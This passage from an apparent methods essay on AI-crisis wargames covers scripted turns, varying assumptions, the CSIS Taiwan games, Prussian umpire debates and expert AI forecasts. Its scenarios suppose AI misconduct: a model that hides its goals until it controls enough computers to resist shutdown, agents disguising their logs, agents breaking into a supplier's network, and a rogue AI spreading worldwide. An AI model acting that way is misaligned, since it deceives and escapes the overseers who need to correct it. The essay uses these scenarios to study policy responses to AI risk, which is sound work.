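A scripted exercise also can't test whether a policy works. Suppose a group in Robot Insurgency recommends isolating data centres in the first turn. In the second turn, set a week later, the AI agents have spread around the world anyway, because the designers wrote no other second turn. The group's recommendation might still have been right. In the European version, the second model removes whatever control the cabinet had gained over the first, so a cabinet that regulated FlowGPT well faces the same threat as one that did nothing. Some officials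 may conclude that regulation is futile, though the exercise would have given them no evidence for it.

The designers therefore take over much of the power that the umpire gives up. They make their choices before play, where outsiders can inspect them, and apply them in the same way to every group. However, the exercise can show only how people respond to the events that the designers chose.

### An experiment with a fixed second move

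A fixed second turn also lets researchers change one detail and see whether people respond differently. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with language models. In its wargame, 107 national security experts formed 21 teams and advised the American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Small Chinese militia vessels were crowding around an American carrier group, which had a new AI-enabled weapon. In the first turn, each team recommended when the ships could open fire and how they should use the weapon. In the second, every team learned, regardless of its advice, that the president had set the weapon to fire automatically and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

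Each team received randomly chosen versions of three details: how accurate the weapon was, how well its crew had trained, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo after the misfire. China's attitude affected what the teams recommended. The crew's training had no detectable effect, and the weapon's accuracy showed only a hint of one. The training may well have mattered, though, because an experiment with ten or eleven teams on each side of a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is very large, such as an action that rises from 20% of teams to 80%.

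Because a team's first move couldn't alter the situation in the second turn, the researchers could also check whether teams behaved consistently. The chance of an aggressive second move was about 90% after an aggressive first move and 67% after a conciliatory one. This is weak evidence of consistency, because the margins of error overlap and the researchers counted even gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive. But the comparison would make little sense in an ordinary wargame, where an aggressive first move would usually make the second turn more dangerous, and nobody could tell whether a team was warlike or responding to the greater danger.

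The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same two moves. Designers might like to test new scripts on simulated players, since the researchers could run 80 simulated games for each set-up. But both models responded clearly to the weapon's accuracy, unlike the human teams, so in this case they would have misled a designer. The models' choices also did not change significantly when the prompt described all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Today's models may do better, but a designer should check them against people before relying on them.

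The experiment could not show whether good advice would have prevented the casualties, since the president ignored all 21 teams.

### Two AI Futures games with opposite endings

The AI Futures exercise isn't scripted, but its organisers sometimes change the starting assumptions. One player described two versions they had played. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent power, and the AIs won easily.

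The player's explanation is plausible. The United States has more computing power and more influence. If the United States proposes a pause, China gains from almost any deal, because China would probably lose the race otherwise. If China proposes a pause, it has little to offer an American government that doesn't fear an AI takeover. China couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

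But two games can't show that this was the cause. The AI's goals come from a random draw, and in the second game the draw produced an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. A gentler AI might have let the humans win. An organiser thought China could have played more boldly. Somebody decided that Brazil was too afraid to help, and another player or umpire might have had it agree to help. Even if the AI had a 50% chance of winning in both versions, two games would end differently half the time.

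The versions also differ in two ways, because the organisers made one government cautious and left the other as the player expects it to be.

| | China as expected | China cautious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US as expected** | Not reported | AIs won |
| **US cautious** | Humans won | Not reported |

Perhaps a pause works only if the United States leads it. Or perhaps the agreement with China adds little and a cautious United States is enough by itself, for instance because its own companies would then slow down. The organisers would have to play the two missing versions to find out, and play each version several times.

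The organisers need at least eight games, four of each version, to compare just two versions. Suppose all four games of one version end well and all four of the other end badly. If the version made no difference, four good and four bad endings would split completely by version only 2 times in 70, or about 3%. With three games of each version, the figure is 2 in 20, or 10%, which is too high for the usual 5% standard. Real results are rarely this clear, so the organisers may well need more than eight games. They can remove one source of noise by drawing four sets of AI goals and using each set once in each version.

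### Changing one assumption, or several at once

RAND plans to change Robot Insurgency in a similar way. In future runs, participants may be able to trace the attack quickly, or the country may have better-protected infrastructure. If groups who can trace the attack still disagree about China, missing information had less to do with the disagreement than the first four runs suggested. RAND would need to run the old version again alongside the new one and randomly assign participants to each. Otherwise, different results might only reflect different participants, such as more analysts in one version.

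Designers can also write alternative second turns for the same first turn. In Robot Insurgency, players always learn that a rogue AI launched the attack. Some groups could instead learn that criminals launched it with ordinary tools, or that China did. Differences between the groups' recommendations would show which ones depend on the rogue AI. Without it, groups might not recommend cooperation with China, but they would probably still recommend protecting the power grid.

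Changing one assumption at a time makes the results easy to interpret, but it can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. Suppose a pause holds only if the American government is cautious and inspectors can detect secret data centres. A designer who starts with neither condition and tests each one alone will see the pause fail both times, and may conclude that neither matters.

She can catch this by varying several assumptions together. Suppose she has time for 16 runs and four contested assumptions, each with two possible values:

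- The AI resists a shutdown, or it doesn't.
- Inspectors can find secret data centres, or they can't.
- Governments act after the first serious accident, or they ignore it.
- AI improves over two years, or over six.

Four assumptions with two possible values each make 16 combinations, so she can play each combination once. She then has eight runs with each value of every assumption. If she instead used the 16 runs to change one assumption at a time, she would have a basic version and four variants, with about three runs of each. Playing every combination gives her more information about each assumption's average effect for the same hours of play, though some combinations may make an odd story. Effects that depend on two assumptions together are still harder to see, because each pair of values occurs in only four runs.

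She could instead roll dice for each assumption before a run and keep the results until the end. The series would then not depend on one person's view of, say, the pace of AI. Intelligence Rising deliberately sets that pace faster than its designers expect. But unlikely values will seldom come up. If a cautious American government has a 10% chance, 24 runs will include about two such governments on average, and have an 8% chance of including none. Somebody also has to choose the 10%, which raises the same questions about panels and combining rules as a table of probabilities.

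### The Taiwan games as a fuller model

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) shows what a large set of variants can look like for a conventional war. It describes 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, built at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. The players moved their forces as they liked, so nobody scripted the course of the war. But written rules and dice settled almost all the fighting, and the umpires used their judgement only when players did something plausible that the rules didn't cover.

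Readers can follow how the designers arrived at some of those rules. For example, the designers estimated that an interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile and that a ship fires two interceptors at each missile, so about 9% of missiles get past them (0.3 × 0.3). Further steps in the calculation account for faulty missiles and the ship's other defences. Several sources supported the 70% figure, but the designers thought it was optimistic, so they also played a version with weaker interception. A critic who prefers 50% can work out that 25% of missiles would get past the interceptors, nearly three times as many.

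The base case gave each assumption its most likely value, according to interviews and earlier research. The designers played it three times, then changed assumptions in a series of variants. They couldn't test every combination, because they had identified 25 uncertain assumptions, and even two values for each would give about 33.5 million combinations. They concentrated on assumptions that were both very uncertain and likely to change the result. Some of these emerged only during play, when it became clear how much the result depended on whether one type of American missile could hit moving ships.

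Cancian and colleagues considered using dice or expert discussion for political decisions, but set the decisions themselves to be sure of covering a range of conditions. In the base case, Japan fights only if China attacks bases on Japanese territory. In other variants, it fights from the first day or not at all. The designers of an AI wargame could likewise set whether a government nationalises a laboratory and vary this between games, instead of having a facilitator improvise the odds.

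Taiwan remained autonomous in most of the scenarios, though the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The variants show what this conclusion depends on, which makes it more useful than a count of victories. Among other things, Taiwan has to keep fighting, and the United States has to be able to fight from its bases in Japan. A reader who thinks Japan would refuse can look at the runs that assume it does.

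Games played with the same assumptions still went differently. Vermilion China's *#26*, a commentary on the games, reports that in two of the three base-case runs the Chinese troops on the island ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, and their position became hopeless only by day 21. If the designers had played the base case once and a variant once, they could easily have mistaken a difference of that size for an effect of the variant.

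Cancian and colleagues give a similar warning. Two of their runs differed only in the assumed competence of Taiwan's army, but the players in one fired off their missiles much faster, for reasons unrelated to that competence. In another run, the Chinese player tried to defend the coast and invade at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Repeated play showed that this was an outlier. They don't claim that their comparisons prove causation, and they describe their conclusions as judgements informed by the runs. They also changed the rules slightly as the runs went on, on players' advice, although they state in their summary that the first and last runs used the same rules.

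CSIS has since used many runs again in *Lights Out?*, which reports on 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with a wide variety of scenarios. AI wargamers could also do many runs if they kept their exercises short. Each Taiwan game took a day, while 24 runs of a two-hour RAND exercise would take 48 hours of play. Justifying the base case would be much harder, because the missile estimates rest on weapons tests and past attacks, while designers of AI wargames have few such sources for how a rogue AI would behave.

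### Outside reviewers and rival designers

Designers can vary only the assumptions they notice. Outsiders may notice others, so organisers could ask a board of them to review the script before the first run. Some finished reports already get a similar review. Smith and colleagues thank two peer reviewers of their Robot Insurgency report, but both were RAND colleagues. Cancian and colleagues had help from a working group and from reviewers inside and outside CSIS. No organiser of AI wargames seems to have published an outside review of a script together with the designers' replies.

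The reviewers would mainly look for conclusions that the script makes almost inevitable. For each event, the designers would write down why they find it plausible and what they expect participants to conclude from it. A reviewer of Robot Insurgency might object that anyone who meets a silent AI with no known motives will ask for research on its motives. The designers could then have the AI make a demand in some of the runs, or keep the event and leave that conclusion out of their findings. Cancian and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas of every military airfield in Japan, but that this conclusion comes from their calculations and the assumptions behind them, not from the wargame.

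Someone other than the designers should choose the reviewers and include people who think the dangers of AI are overstated. Even then, reviewers tend to refine the scenario they are given, and may correct details such as which ministry answers the telephone without changing the plot.

A team with opposite views could instead build its own version. Both teams would start from the same question, such as what a government needs to handle a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and use the same roles and the same two hours. The sceptics might keep RAND's first turn but write a different second one, in which, a week later, companies have removed most of the AI agents and the largest losses come from governments that switched off systems the agents had never reached. It matters that sceptics write this version themselves, because a worried designer may write a weak version of their view.

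The organisers would then assign participants to the two versions at random. If both groups ask for faster ways to trace an attack, that request doesn't depend on either team's plot. Participants in Robot Insurgency also discussed ways to attack the rogue AI, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. If only the groups in RAND's version discuss electromagnetic pulse weapons, officials will know that the case for them depends on an AI spreading as RAND's designers imagined.

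The main difficulty is recruiting enough participants. RAND's four runs needed 50 people, including several former senior officials with little time to spare. Ten runs of each version, with at least ten people per run, would need at least 200.

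## How far can umpires be bound when the questions have no precedent?

A scripted exercise needs few rulings because the players can't change what happens next. If organisers want the players' choices to matter, they need an umpire and have to decide how tightly to bind her with rules. Prussian officers argued about this in the 1870s, and both sides made points that apply to AI games.

### Dice or experienced officers

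In 1824 a Prussian artillery lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, presented a wargame in which an umpire settled fights with specially made dice. *Kriegsspiel dice* (Heinemann, 2024) explains that the umpire compared the sizes of the two forces and picked the matching die. The die for equal forces gave each side a 50% chance, and other dice covered advantages of up to 4 to 1. Rules about terrain and circumstances could then move a unit to a worse die. Reisswitz wanted chance in the game because soldiers' nerves vary and officers misjudge distances. He also thought that if the same attack always had the same result, players would calculate the best attack and have no need for reserves.

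Reisswitz took his casualty rates from tests on a shooting range. They were so high that other officers reworked them within a few years, and a new edition in 1846 made infantry fire deadlier again. Nobody shoots back at soldiers on a range, so somebody had to judge how the measurements would carry over to battle. AI wargamers have to make a similar judgment about results from AISI's simulated networks, which have no security team.

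By the 1870s many officers were tired of the dice tables. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, describes the complaints of Jacob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the Franco-Prussian War. In Meckel's example, three platoons attack across open ground against two platoons in a strong defensive position, and lose a third of their men on the way. The two sides are now equal in number, so the rules give the attackers a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd because the attackers' morale would suffer long before they had lost that many men. He wanted to keep the dice but give the umpire much more control over the odds. After each round of fighting, the umpire would reassess the situation and choose which column of the table to roll on, so the attackers' odds could fall from "medium" to "small" to "smallest".

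Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a general staff officer, went further in 1876 and dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules. The umpire decided each result and gave reasons in the discussion afterwards. This saved a lot of time. Farrand Sayre, an American general, recommended these "free" games to his compatriots because "rigid" games, which kept the detailed rules, had tried even German patience, and "we have less patience than the Germans". The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)* adds that many players had begun to use and abuse the rules to win instead of studying military problems.

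The defenders of dice had a good reply. According to Heinemann, Julius Naumann warned in 1877 that players would see an umpire's free decisions as biased, and that few umpires had much combat experience, if any. Others pointed out that free games needed very good umpires. The general staff could supply them, but an ordinary regiment might be better off with the rules.

Neither rule-bound nor free games completely replaced the other. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected 18 Prussian rulebooks published between 1824 and 1903. Sixteen use dice, one lets the umpire choose whether to use them, and one doesn't use them. The count probably understates how common free games were, since a game without rules has little need for a rulebook. Schuurman writes that most later German games were free.

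Reisswitz was right that battles need an element of chance, and Naumann was right that fixed rules protect a game from the umpire's preferences, or at least from the suspicion that those preferences decided it. Meckel and Verdy were also right that a rule can give absurd results in a situation its author didn't foresee, and that an experienced officer will notice. But their remedy depended on umpires who knew the kind of war they were ruling on. The general staff had such people in the 1870s because Prussia had just fought several wars.

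### The same dispute about AI

Players in AI games constantly invent moves that no table covers. A table might give a government a 60% chance of shutting down a data centre by order. If the company's player has already moved the computers onto a ship in international waters, an umpire who still rolls against 60% gets a result as silly as the one with Meckel's platoons. Players can also exploit a table they have read. If every safety project earns a bonus, somebody will split one project into five to collect five bonuses.

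The player who wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but got hurried, improvised calls, had a complaint that applies to both tables and umpires. A table can't cover a strategy its author never imagined, and an umpire with one minute to think may not judge it well. Tables can still help such players indirectly, because using them for routine rulings leaves the umpire more time for unusual ones.

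Naumann's worry now applies to every umpire, which is the case against relying on their judgement. None of them has lived through a crisis involving an AI far more capable than people. Downes-Martin, who argued that umpires dominate games about novel problems, cites research suggesting that experience can make this worse. Older and more experienced people tend to be overconfident about controlling events outside their control, because they assume that the skills behind their past successes still apply. A distinguished umpire might then be surer of her rulings than a beginner without being more accurate.

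Downes-Martin infers this from studies of people who weren't umpires, and nobody seems to have tested it on umpires. But researchers have compared experts' forecasts about AI with what happened, which gives some idea of how reliable the experts' judgement is.

### How well have experts predicted AI?

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, specialists gave the actual results an average chance of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Knowing the field helped, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred.

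More recent forecasts have had the same fault. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them, and the Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

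That conclusion rests on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so 33% means five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve such problems 14% of the time would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

Another survey supports the Institute's conclusion. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task can be, in a human expert's working time, before an AI's success rate falls below 80%. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. But growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months,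 and at that pace AI would reach eight hours around September 2027. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the experts expect progress to slow sharply.

An umpire can't correct for this by making everything happen faster. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

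How well people forecast AI also depends on what they are forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's year-ahead forecasts. Across five tests of AI ability, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two, fairly close on two, and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a cybersecurity test. But forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

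OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are rose for cybersecurity, for weapons such as biological ones, and for acting autonomously. The median forecasts gave those rises chances of 60%, 30% and 65%. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 12%. Three outcomes are too few to show that the forecasters were bad at predicting these ratings, but they don't show any particular skill either.

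The choice of expert may matter less than the method. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public but failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and even the median forecast didn't clearly beat it. An umpire who has a trend to extend should therefore usually extend it, even against her instinct.

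But many rulings have no trend to draw on. For those, the comparison with the public is more relevant, and it suggests that informed judgement is worth having. None of these records measures how well anyone predicts whether a very capable AI would hide its goals, because no one knows the answer yet.

### Sorting the questions

Some questions about an AI crisis have much better evidence behind them than others, though people often call everything in such a crisis unprecedented. Researchers have measured how well models attack certain computer networks. Other questions have no measurements, but something similar has happened, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

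That intrusion shows that AI agents can break into a real company, and it gives an umpire a real example of how companies respond. To estimate how often such intrusions happen, she would also need to know how many similar agents had the opportunity and didn't take it. The case is an even worse guide to how often companies notice intrusions, because the ones nobody notices never become known.

Other questions depend on theory. Two well-informed people can know every measurement and incident and still disagree about whether a far more capable system would hide its goals. One may think training mostly produces systems whose goals match their behaviour, while the other may think a system clever enough to recognise a test will behave well until it no longer needs to.

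The organisers can use a different method for each kind of question.

| What the answer rests on | Example | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurements or a steady trend | Can the AI complete a day-long programming task? | Use the chance in a table fixed before play |
| A few similar cases | Does a company notice that AI agents have broken in? | Let the umpire choose a chance within limits fixed before play |
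| Contested theory | Would a far more capable AI hide its goals? | Play both answers |

The organisers need a test for telling the last two apart, or the umpire will do it by instinct. They could ask five panellists with differing views for estimates, drop the highest and lowest, and measure the range of the other three. Estimates of 30%, 50%, 65%, 85% and 95% leave a range of 50–85%, and the umpire would have to stay within it. Estimates of 5%, 10%, 40%, 80% and 90% leave 10–80%, which would hardly bind her, so the organisers would play both answers. A cut-off of 40 points would separate these two cases. That number is arbitrary, but the organisers should set it before anyone sees the estimates.

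A wide gap can also mean that some panellists don't know a relevant fact. The organisers can ask each one what would change her mind. If she names something that can be looked up, the organisers should look it up and ask again.

Limits on the chances an umpire can assign leave her some freedom, much as Meckel's columns did, but reduce how far small preferences can compound. If an AI takeover needs four successes and the umpire can set the chance of each between 10% and 90%, the AI's overall chance of winning can range from 0.01% to 66%. With limits of 40% and 60%, it can range only from 3% to 13%.

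### Playing both branches

When a ruling depends on contested theory, the organisers can play the rest of the game once under each answer. They can then report both results without assigning the theory a probability, for example "if the AI was hiding its goals, the laboratory lost control, and if it wasn't, the laboratory won the race". Decisions that help in both branches are especially useful to identify, because people can support them without settling the dispute.

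Splitting a game late saves time. If a four-hour game splits after three hours, both branches together take five hours, compared with eight for two complete games. But the same players can't easily play both branches. Background notes for a 2020 wargaming course in Australia suggest rewinding a game to a disputed ruling, but warn that players may not be able to forget the first version. Someone who got into trouble by being aggressive may play more cautiously the next time. The notes add that analysts may mix up events from the two versions and that players often don't have time for a replay.

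If there are enough people to fill the important roles twice, it is better to divide the players into two groups at the split, each with its own umpire. One pair of branches still can't show what the AI's goals caused, as with the two AI Futures games that ended in opposite ways.

The organisers also have to avoid giving away the answer. If they stop the game to announce a split over whether the AI is deceiving everyone, every player will start to suspect it. An AI that hides its goals well looks the same as one with nothing to hide, so the umpire can leave the question open until the answer would change something a player could observe. But a person playing the AI needs to know its goals from the start, so the organisers have to set them before play and run a complete game for each version of those goals.

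Each further split doubles the work. One contested question gives two branches, and four give 16, so most games can split on only the one or perhaps two questions most likely to change the ending.

### When the umpire may override the table

Some rulings will still need an exception, as with the data centre on a ship. The organisers should agree in advance on how to make one:

1. The umpire or any player may ask for an override. An observer who has no role in the game decides whether to allow it, and hears secret requests in private.
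2. The request must come before the dice roll.
3. The only acceptable ground is that something already established in the run makes the table's entry inapplicable. A result that would be dull, embarrassing or inconvenient isn't a ground.
4. The umpire writes one sentence of explanation, along with the table's chance and her own.
5. She rolls once and reads the roll against both numbers. Her own number decides what happens in the game, and the record shows what the table would have given.

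In the ship example, the table gives the government's shutdown a 60% chance of working, but the umpire might lower that to 20% because the government's police can't board without help. If she then rolls 45 on a hundred-sided die, the shutdown fails, though it would have worked at the table's odds. An override that moves the chance by 40 points changes the result on only 40% of rolls, so a reader of the record can ignore most overrides and examine the ones that changed the result.

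The organisers can also check which side the overrides favour. If an umpire overrides the table ten times and nine of the overrides help the AI, she may have a good reason each time. But if each override were equally likely to help or hurt the AI, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time.

Sometimes the organisers need to continue after a dice roll has ended the game, for example because forty people have set aside the whole day. They can resume play, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge did when they refloated the fleet, provided that they record the first ending as the result and treat the rest as a separate training session.

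### Three rulings

All three of these examples come from an imaginary game that begins in January 2027.

In the first, the laboratory's player wants to know whether her next model, due in December, can do a programmer's full day of work. METR's measurements show a trend, so the umpire uses the table. The entry might give a 70% chance of reaching eight hours by December, which allows for some slowdown from the trend, which would get there in September. An umpire who privately agrees with the median expert that it will take until 2030 still has to roll against 70%.

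Then the player assigns half of her company's computers to having AI do AI research. The trend reflects how companies worked before her order, so the question moves from the table to contested theory. People disagree strongly about what existing measurements of AI's research ability imply. Partly for that reason, METR (2025) ran a pilot survey on this subject with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much progress would accelerate. Such orders will be common, since players in AI games spend much of their time trying to break trends. Umpires can still handle the question within the scheme by playing a fast and a slow version, but that uses up a split.

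In the second ruling, the laboratory's agents break into a supplier's network during a test, and the umpire must decide how likely the laboratory is to find out within the two-month turn. The panel requires an answer between 50% and 85%. The chief executive has told staff to read the agents' logs every day, so the umpire says 80%. Another umpire, who thinks the agents would disguise their logs, might have said 20% without the limits, but now she can't go below 50%. The limits therefore reduce the gap between these two umpires from 60 percentage points to at most 30.

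If the panel was too optimistic because its members knew only of intrusions that had been discovered, both umpires will be too. The limits also become less reliable as the AI in the game improves, because a past case involving ordinary agents is little guide to a system that understands the logs better than the staff do. The organisers can reduce this problem by stating the highest level of AI ability the limits cover. Above that level, the panel's estimates would probably differ enough to require two branches.

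In the third, the laboratory tests a model much more capable than any before it, finds no hidden goals and releases it. The panel's estimates range from 10% to 80%, so the organisers divide the players into two groups. Both hear that the tests found nothing. The model has no hidden goals in one group's game, but in the other's it is waiting until it controls enough computers to resist a shutdown.

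The second group's umpire now has to decide how long the model waits, whether it makes any mistakes, whether other copies help it, and whether it can deceive the staff who check its work. Playing out two answers to each question would turn her branch into 16, and no table or past case can narrow the choice. She can write down her assumptions before the next turn and keep to them for the rest of the run, which stops her from changing them to suit the story. But they are still her own guesses about how a deceptive AI would behave, and they largely determine whether the laboratory keeps control.
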